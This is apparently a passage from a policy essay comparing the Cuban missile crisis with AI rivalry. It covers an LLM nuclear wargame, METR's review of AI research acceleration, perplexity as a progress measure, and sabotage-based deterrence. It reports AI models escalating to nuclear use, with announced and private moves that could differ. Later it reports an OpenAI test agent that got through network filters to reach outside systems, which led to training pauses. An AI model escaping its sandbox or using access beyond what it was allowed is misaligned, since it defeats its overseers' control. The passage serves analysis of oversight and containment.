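Deadlines may also change how decision-makers behave. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested for this in three AI language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban crisis.

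Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the one announced. Neither side could see the other's choice beforehand. The models picked from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike, but the models saw only the descriptions. The program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

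Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
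| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of one game over mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and would have no later turn in which to recover, so it chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

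The other two models hardly changed how far they escalated on average. Claude's results got worse mainly because GPT-5.2 became a more dangerous opponent, winning all three deadline games against Claude after losing all three open-ended ones. The experiment therefore shows a strong deadline effect in only one of the three models.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, and the accident rule raised them to the maximum.

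The games are too few to measure the effect precisely. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline was not necessarily the cause. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that defeat would destroy their government and that they must consider every option. Neither story appeared in the open-ended games.

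The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a wide enough gap could win the game at once, so a model that was losing on the last turn had little reason to hold back. But Kennedy's crisis would not have ended when the last missile became ready, and he would have had to live with the consequences of any attack.

The models also never tried the kind of settlement that ended the real crisis, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions within a week of Kennedy's speech. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. After a model took a nuclear-level action, its rival backed down only about a quarter of the time, but the games provide little evidence about whether threats work when the opponent also has an acceptable way out.

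There are good reasons not to treat the models as stand-ins for human leaders. They had no families or cities to lose, and Payne suggests that the absence of fear may help explain why they used nuclear weapons so readily. They were also trained on a great deal of writing about Cold War strategy, so their statements about credibility and resolve may partly repeat it. In an earlier study that Payne cites, by Lamparth and colleagues, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

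The results are more informative about AI advisers. GPT-5.2 looked restrained when it had plenty of time, so a government that had tested it only in open-ended games would not have known how it behaved near a deadline. Newer models have replaced all three, so anyone considering one for this work would need to repeat the tests, running the same crisis with and without a time limit.

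## Could a government tell that a rival's AI system is nearly finished?

A government could probably tell that a rival had a large AI project, but it would struggle to tell how close the project was to producing a dangerous system. In 2026 evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and could still give only a wide range for how fast its models were improving. An intelligence agency watching from abroad would usually know less than they did.

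In 1962, American analysts could count the Soviet launchers in Cuba. The Soviet Union had already deployed R-12 missiles at home, so the analysts also knew what a finished site looked like and roughly how long crews took to prepare a missile. They dated the completion of the whole R-12 force in Cuba to within about a day, though they never saw a warhead. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI system that governments fear most, so analysts would have no finished example to compare with a rival's project.

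### What could an outsider see?

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Images of data centres | The size of the site, its cooling and power equipment, and the pace of construction | Which chips are inside and what they are doing |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing the rival could do | Smuggled or rented chips, and how many of the chips are training new models |
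| Power use | Whether a site is running, and how hard | Whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one |
| Human sources | Plans, test results and opinions inside the project | Whether the source sees the whole project or judges its pace correctly |
| Published models | What the rival could do when it finished them | What it has built since |

Timing is especially hard to work out from hardware. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months. If a data centre had run at full power for two months, analysts could not tell whether its owner was halfway through such a run, finishing one that had begun elsewhere, or answering customers' questions. Pretraining is followed by reinforcement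 learning, in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems, and this stage has no fixed length.

Counting chips also misses improvements in how developers use them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computing power than in 2019 for the same result. These models were tiny compared with the leading ones, so the exact figure may not apply to larger models.

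A well-placed human source could fill some of these gaps, but people inside a project can misjudge it too. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It judged a staff survey in the report to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026). An agency that had recruited one researcher would be relying on an even smaller sample.

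### What would "operational" mean?

In 1962 analysts distinguished a site that could launch some missiles from one that could fire its whole first load and then reload. An AI system could similarly count as operational at several points, which may be months apart.

The end of training is an unclear marker of when an AI system is finished, because developers can keep improving a model through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Internal use may matter more, since a model is already useful once a company's staff can use it to write code or find security flaws, and the company need not announce this. Deployment to customers is much easier to observe, but by then a government worried about a rival's military or research lead might have missed its deadline for acting.

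Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's help with the research rather than extra computing power.

Anthropic and its evaluators did not agree on whether it had crossed this threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, but added in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it thought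 those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which was probably the same test.

According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. The filing came more than 100 days after 15 July. The Soviet crews in Cuba had needed only 48 days after the first missile delivery to get all 24 launchers ready.

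A stricter definition would put the deadline later. METR's evaluators found in October that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. A government that feared faster research could therefore decide that its deadline had passed, while one that feared fully automated research could decide from the same evidence that it still had time.

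### What did METR learn from inside Anthropic?

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

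The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Measurement is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One reason is that the best models already pass most questions on many tests.

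A modest increase in the rate of progress can bring a deadline much closer. A dangerous capability that is two years away at the old rate would be about 18 months away at 1.3 times that rate, 13 months at 1.9 times and 8 months at three times. If faster progress causes further acceleration, it could be closer still. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, writes that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year.

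METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. A rival government that stole the full text would still have had to decide what the evidence meant. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

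The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Analysts counting Anthropic's chips might therefore have seen nothing to explain the change. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later.

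METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a good reason to give its judgment more weight, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. The difference matters for the deadline because a one-off gain would make progress faster but keep it steady, whereas AI that speeds up research could help build models that speed it up further.

Cotra also estimates how much AI must be helping each researcher. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model, discovering better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Progress on methods then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff had informally reported, because the easiest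 discoveries run out.

The squaring also magnifies errors. An analyst who thought methods were improving twice as fast, when they were really improving three times as fast, would estimate a fourfold gain in labour instead of a ninefold one.

### Would perplexity be a better yardstick?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a simpler measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word or part of a word is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

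Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits that combine perplexity with other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal was for cooperation between developers, but a shared measure like this would also appeal to a government trying to follow a rival's progress.

OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

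The cause of the change is unclear. gw thinks OpenAI may have been catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once to a model it finished around March 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

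Indexes of overall capability do not show the same break. METR suggested on 5 December that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is only a hypothesis. So even a foreign government with OpenAI's exact figures would not know whether AI was speeding up research or the company was clearing a backlog.

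Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A government that followed only this measure would have thought OpenAI was making little progress during some of its most important advances.

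Lorica reports that Anthropic has two further worries about a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the delay to find better ways to train models. In either case, the models would be less safe than the agreed limit suggested.

A government would also have trouble checking a rival's perplexity score. Scores depend on how a developer divides text into pieces and on which text it uses for the test, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. In November 1962 American sailors could check the Soviet figure of 42 missiles by counting the cylinders on the ships' decks. To check a perplexity score, inspectors would have to run the model on text it had not been trained on, and they would need some assurance that they had been given the developer's best model. Pachocki acknowledged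 that publishing the scores helped OpenAI's competitors. A government that thought it was in a race would have an even stronger reason to keep them secret.

### Unreleased models and undisclosed methods

Unreleased models and undisclosed methods are the closest counterpart to the nuclear warheads in Cuba that American analysts never saw. A warhead made a known launcher far more dangerous, and a better training method can do the same for a known data centre.

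Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have seen one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation. Nostalgebraist disagrees and thinks the acceleration is visible in the public models alone. Even if nostalgebraist is right, the public record shows the acceleration only after a delay, and Anthropic's unreleased models were still better than its released ones.

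AI developers' methods are better hidden than their models. METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or details about what might slow Anthropic down. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers, which is also the information a rival government would most want.

American planners in 1962 assumed that the warheads they had not found might be in Cuba. A government could likewise assume that a rival's best model is ahead of its best published one. This assumption is sensible but does not show how far ahead the model is. Hidden models are also harder to find than hidden warheads, which needed ships, vans and guarded bunkers. A developer can copy a model to another data centre without moving anything that a satellite could photograph.

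### Arnold's objection to deterrence by sabotage

These gaps are a serious problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They believe states can deter a rival from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states could not observe one another well enough for this to work reliably.

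Arnold's first reason is that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence agency to confirm. Development is spread over many laboratories, which stretches the agencies' resources. Finally, spying can raise tensions, because stolen secrets that reveal a rival's progress can also help the thief catch up.

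Mistakes in either direction could be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. Washington might also miss a new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead. Arnold also fears that each side would try to attack first because it expected the other to attack on weak evidence.

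*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, partly anticipated this problem. It says states would need to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody sabotages a data centre that merely serves consumers. It predicts that espionage will be relatively easy, and that AI-assisted verification will help later, when developers need less centralised computing. Arnold replies that such verification tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

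Defenders of MAIM could also argue that deterrence does not require certainty. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of being discovered may hold back, just as Khrushchev had to take the threat of an airstrike seriously without knowing whether Kennedy would order one. This is a fair answer to the worry about missed projects, but it doesn't address the worry about false alarms, since a state willing to act on partial evidence will sometimes sabotage the wrong project.

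The evidence from 2026 supports Arnold most strongly on hardware, because METR did not find faster growth in training compute behind Anthropic's acceleration. It supports him less on speed, because he considers a breakthrough that takes minutes, hours or days, and Anthropic's acceleration lasted long enough for evaluators to study it as it happened. Researchers still need chips to test ideas, so counting chips can help show which projects are too small to worry about.

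The two countries would also differ in how well they could observe each other. Arnold thinks American laboratories have been easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing models openly. China might therefore know fairly well how far an American project had got while Washington had to guess about a Chinese one, which would make Washington more likely to raise a false alarm.

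Arnold recommends tracking more kinds of evidence, including algorithms, data, talent and energy, and agreeing on clear thresholds for action. More evidence would help, but Anthropic's experience suggests that even with a written threshold, it may not be clear when a company has crossed it. A rival government would have to make that judgment without the company's data, and possibly while the company was trying to mislead it.

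## What could a government do, short of attack, about a rival's nearly finished AI system?

A government could cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips, publicly demand that it stop, and offer to hold back its own developers under inspection. The chip cutoff is most like a naval blockade and, like one, does nothing about what the rival has already installed. An inspected pause on both sides would do more, but the rival would have to agree to it. OpenAI paused its own training twice in 2026, which shows that a company can stop, but it doesn't show that two governments could agree to do so.

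### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, MAIM, starts from the fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Rivals would have a reason to stop a state from building such a system, because a state that alone controlled one might be able to overpower every other state, and a state that lost control of one might endanger them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and want governments to organise those threats so that nobody acts in a panic.

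A government could sabotage a rival's AI project in steps, escalating from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that the early steps should show the rival that others are alarmed and willing to go further. They also want governments to discuss in advance which projects would provoke them, to open data centres to some form of checking, and to avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

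Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to act before a rival finishes its AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and see it as a way to gain some years until states can check on one another reliably. MAIM has no real equivalent of Kennedy's first move, because even its lowest step of escalation would damage the rival's project, while the quarantine of Cuba damaged nothing.

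### What the critics say

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised several objections to threatening an attack on a rival's AI targets, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They think the threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of such targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for acting. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

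Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects depend on huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide or protect, so a state would not have to hit everything to stop one project. This is a good answer as long as development stays concentrated in a few places. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the race itself and say the danger would exist without MAIM. They are probably right, though a declared policy of sabotage could still make both sides quicker to act on a mistake.

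Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that a state's loss from halting a project would be "essentially the same" as its loss from sabotage. This is the hardest objection for a government that wants a rival to stop. In Ellsberg's terms, a rival that would lose 100 whether it stopped or was sabotaged should give in only if it is certain of sabotage. If it would lose 60 by stopping, it should give in once it thought the chance of sabotage was above 60 per cent. In practice a state that stops keeps its chips, staff and models, so it loses less than it would from sabotage, but the difference may be small enough that the government needs to pair its threat with an offer.

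Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That may be true, but slowing a project and learning about it does not stop it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence. They argue that no country gains by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They think deterrence might slow such a race, but they see two dangers in using it. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and covert sabotage, a rival government could stop them only with missiles, and it might fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced system. States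 under this pressure might also build AI systems meant to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that both points can be answered. A race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and slower progress would give researchers more time to make AI systems behave as intended. They are undecided about deterrence and much more confident about agreements that each side can check.

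David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a believable threat. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he also argues that intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They reply that it would take months to years by most forecasts, and that red lines need not be precise. For example, American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

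Ambiguity is more useful for deterring a rival than for getting it to stop. A developer that doesn't know which step would provoke a response may stay well short of it, but one that has already taken that step needs to know what it must do, and it couldn't learn that from an unexplained failure in its data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and also that early sabotage can serve as a message. It is hard to see how it could do both, since a rival that blamed its own engineers would not know that anyone had demanded anything of it.

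### What would a chip cutoff stop?

The quarantine's first purpose was to stop further deliveries, and a chip cutoff could do the same. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so a cutoff in a crisis would tighten an existing measure. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. China does not sell American developers the chips they train on, so it could cut off their supply only by interfering with another country's exports.

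An invented example shows how slowly a cutoff would work. Suppose a rival has 100,000 advanced chips and adds 10,000 a month.

| Time after the cutoff | Chips without a cutoff | Chips with a complete cutoff | Chips if smugglers bring in 3,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 130,000 | 100,000 (23% fewer) | 109,000 (16% fewer) |
| 12 months | 220,000 | 100,000 (55% fewer) | 136,000 (38% fewer) |

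A training run of three or four months could therefore finish almost undisturbed on the chips already in place. Smuggling matters more the longer the cutoff lasts. So does renting, because a developer can use chips in another country without importing them.

Better methods would also make the existing chips more useful. If methods kept improving at the average rate that Patel and Han's small models imply for 2019 to 2025, after a year the same chips would do the work of nearly twice as many. In discussing sabotage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while rather than stop it for good, because advances in algorithms do not depend on any particular data centre.

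The chips a rival has already installed are like the R-12 missiles, which the quarantine could not stop because they were already ashore in Cuba. The chips it has yet to receive are like the R-14s, which had not arrived. Cutting off chip shipments could delay the dangerous system for a long time if it needs those later chips, but would come too late if it doesn't. A cutoff could even make the rival hurry, much as Statsenko's crews got their last regiment ready five days early after Kennedy's speech.

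A government could reverse a cutoff of chip exports by granting licences again. But a rival that had started making its own chips in the meantime would probably not stop, so a second cutoff would be a weaker threat than the first.

### Showing resolve with a public demand

A government that imposes a cutoff loses some trade and goodwill, which helps show that it is serious. A public demand for a standstill would be quicker. It would send a signal the day a leader made it, and it would be as hard to take back as Kennedy's speech.

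The demand would have to be narrow enough for the rival to accept. Destroying its best model would be a large concession, and nobody could confirm that the rival had done it. A government could instead demand that the rival not use its new model to build the next one, which is a smaller concession and close to Hendrycks and Khoja's red line. The rival would keep its model, its customers and its scientists, just as Kennedy's demand left Castro in power.

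Even the narrow demand that a rival stop using its model for research would be harder to verify than Kennedy's. Kennedy could photograph the missile sites every day to see whether work had stopped, but a company that complied would look much the same from outside as one that did not. The government making the demand would then have to choose between trusting the rival and escalating on a guess.

Going public may also be difficult. Kennedy's representatives showed photographs to the United Nations, but a government that had learned of a rival's progress from someone inside the company could not produce its evidence without endangering that person. Without the evidence, other governments might reasonably doubt its claim.

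### How could talks gain time?

The quarantine gave Kennedy and Khrushchev several days to exchange letters, although work on the missile sites continued. Continued work during talks would be a bigger problem with AI. The crews in Cuba could finish only the 24 launchers they had, but a developer could keep improving its system for as long as the talks lasted, and might use the system to speed up the work.

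A pause would deal with this more directly than a cutoff, and OpenAI's experience shows that a leading developer can carry one out. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that on 20 September an AI agent in a restricted test environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it 3 minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its latest models and halted internal runs in which they used tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

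OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the pause was the company's second in three months. The first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was part of a wider slowdown in which the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

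The company has also made training runs easier to stop quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules that require staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed in the September incident. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

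A government negotiating a pause would therefore have to worry mainly about whether the other side had stopped, and much less about whether it could. OpenAI dates its pause from 20 September but announced it on the 25th, so for five days the public did not know that one of the world's leading developers had halted its main work. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

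Restarting after a halt can also mean losing progress. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned to begin a new one. Two governments would have to agree in advance whether a halted run could continue from where it stopped, because the side closer to finishing would gain more from resuming.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed something milder than a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible American legislation that would require a company with a significantly more capable new model to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could make the wait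 much longer. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily.

Researchers quickly estimated how much time this would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used the same model of AI progress, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Their figures support each other less than they seem to, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

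| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Each new model brings another wait, so the total delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait. It is still fairly short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

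The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström was scathing about Anthropic's 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the danger to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the company is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when it should stop the car. His complaint is fair if the aim is to make AI safe. For diplomacy, four months would be long by the standards of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the main terms within six days of the speech, but it might not be long enough to negotiate inspections from scratch.

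The bigger limitation is that both examples are American. OpenAI and Anthropic acted voluntarily, and Amodei's legislation would not bind a Chinese company. Neither would the other proposals made that September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. A public letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked all the leading developers to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify.

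Governments had done less. Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, according to Condon, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding about an accident, but it does not slow either side down.

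### Who should stop first?

Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China.

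The 1962 crisis partly supports Amodei's order of steps. Kennedy applied pressure first and made concessions at the end, partly because he thought an early offer would invite larger demands. But Khrushchev had deceived him and was the only one installing missiles in Cuba. If both sides are building the dangerous system, a government that demands a halt while it keeps building is not very convincing, and stopping first may be the best evidence of its sincerity.

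Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoff tables to show when restraint makes sense. Supporters of racing assume that each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and that a country racing alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. With those payoffs, racing is better whatever the other country does. After accounting for the risks of racing and the benefits of cooperation, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the payoffs at 5 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 3 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0.

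With those final numbers, a country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If that chance is q, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the exact threshold means little. The example still shows that inspections can help by making a country more confident that the other is holding back, even though they can't change what it wants.

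### Can anyone check a standstill?

Large data centres would be the easiest to check. Hendrycks and Khoja mention verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect the buildings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the most advanced AI development to keep needing large clusters of chips, which are fairly easy to monitor, though inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

A finished model is much harder to check than a missile. American sailors could count the missiles at sea as they left Cuba in 1962, but a developer could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and no count of deleted copies would show how many remained. An agreement could sensibly limit what each side does with its large data centres, but a promise to delete a model would rest mostly on trust.

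Copying also makes it harder to know which projects an agreement must cover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a competitor may be able to catch up by stealing a model. Pausing two national projects would not help much if someone else had already taken a copy and was improving it.

| Measure | What it could do | How fast it acts | Can it be undone? | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
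| Chip cutoff | Stop additions and show resolve | The order takes effect within days, but the shortage grows over months | Yes, though the rival may have started making its own chips | Installed chips, finished models and better methods |
| Public demand for a standstill | Show resolve and state a limited aim | At once | Hardly, without an obvious retreat | Everything, unless the rival complies |
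| Inspected pause | Leave time for talks | Developers can stop within minutes, but agreeing on inspection could take months | Yes, though a halted run may be lost | Chips, staff, copies of the model and research that needs little computing power |
| Reciprocal limits, such as a shared waiting period | Give both sides a reason to comply | Slowly, because the effect builds up over several models | Yes, but a side that pulls out may not be trusted again | Both projects, at a slower pace |

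### Keeping a stronger step ready

Kennedy's quarantine was believable partly because an airstrike could follow it. A government facing a rival's AI project could hold wider economic sanctions in reserve, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest as a starting point for enforcing agreements. Sanctions would take time to hurt, and a rival close to finishing might endure them.

The threat of sabotage would work faster, but it might not last. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. Even if it couldn't, damaging a data centre would achieve little once copies of the finished model were stored elsewhere. Kennedy worried that waiting would make a strike on Cuba less effective. A government facing a nearly finished AI system would have more reason to worry, because the threat of sabotage could lose most of its value as soon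 as the model was copied.

A government might have to consider living with the rival's finished system, as McNamara at first suggested doing with the missiles. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one country complete control. He recommends keeping up with the rival, watching it closely and making society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, partly so that the United States does not have to slow its own progress.

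This is the least provocative choice, and a good one if Mazarr is right about the pace. If he is wrong, the government loses the chance to stop a rival while it still can. The choice also conflicts with inspection, because his plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry to protect it from attack. A Chinese analyst would find a dispersed industry harder to check and might suspect that a larger project was hidden within it.

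### What could play the part of the Jupiters?

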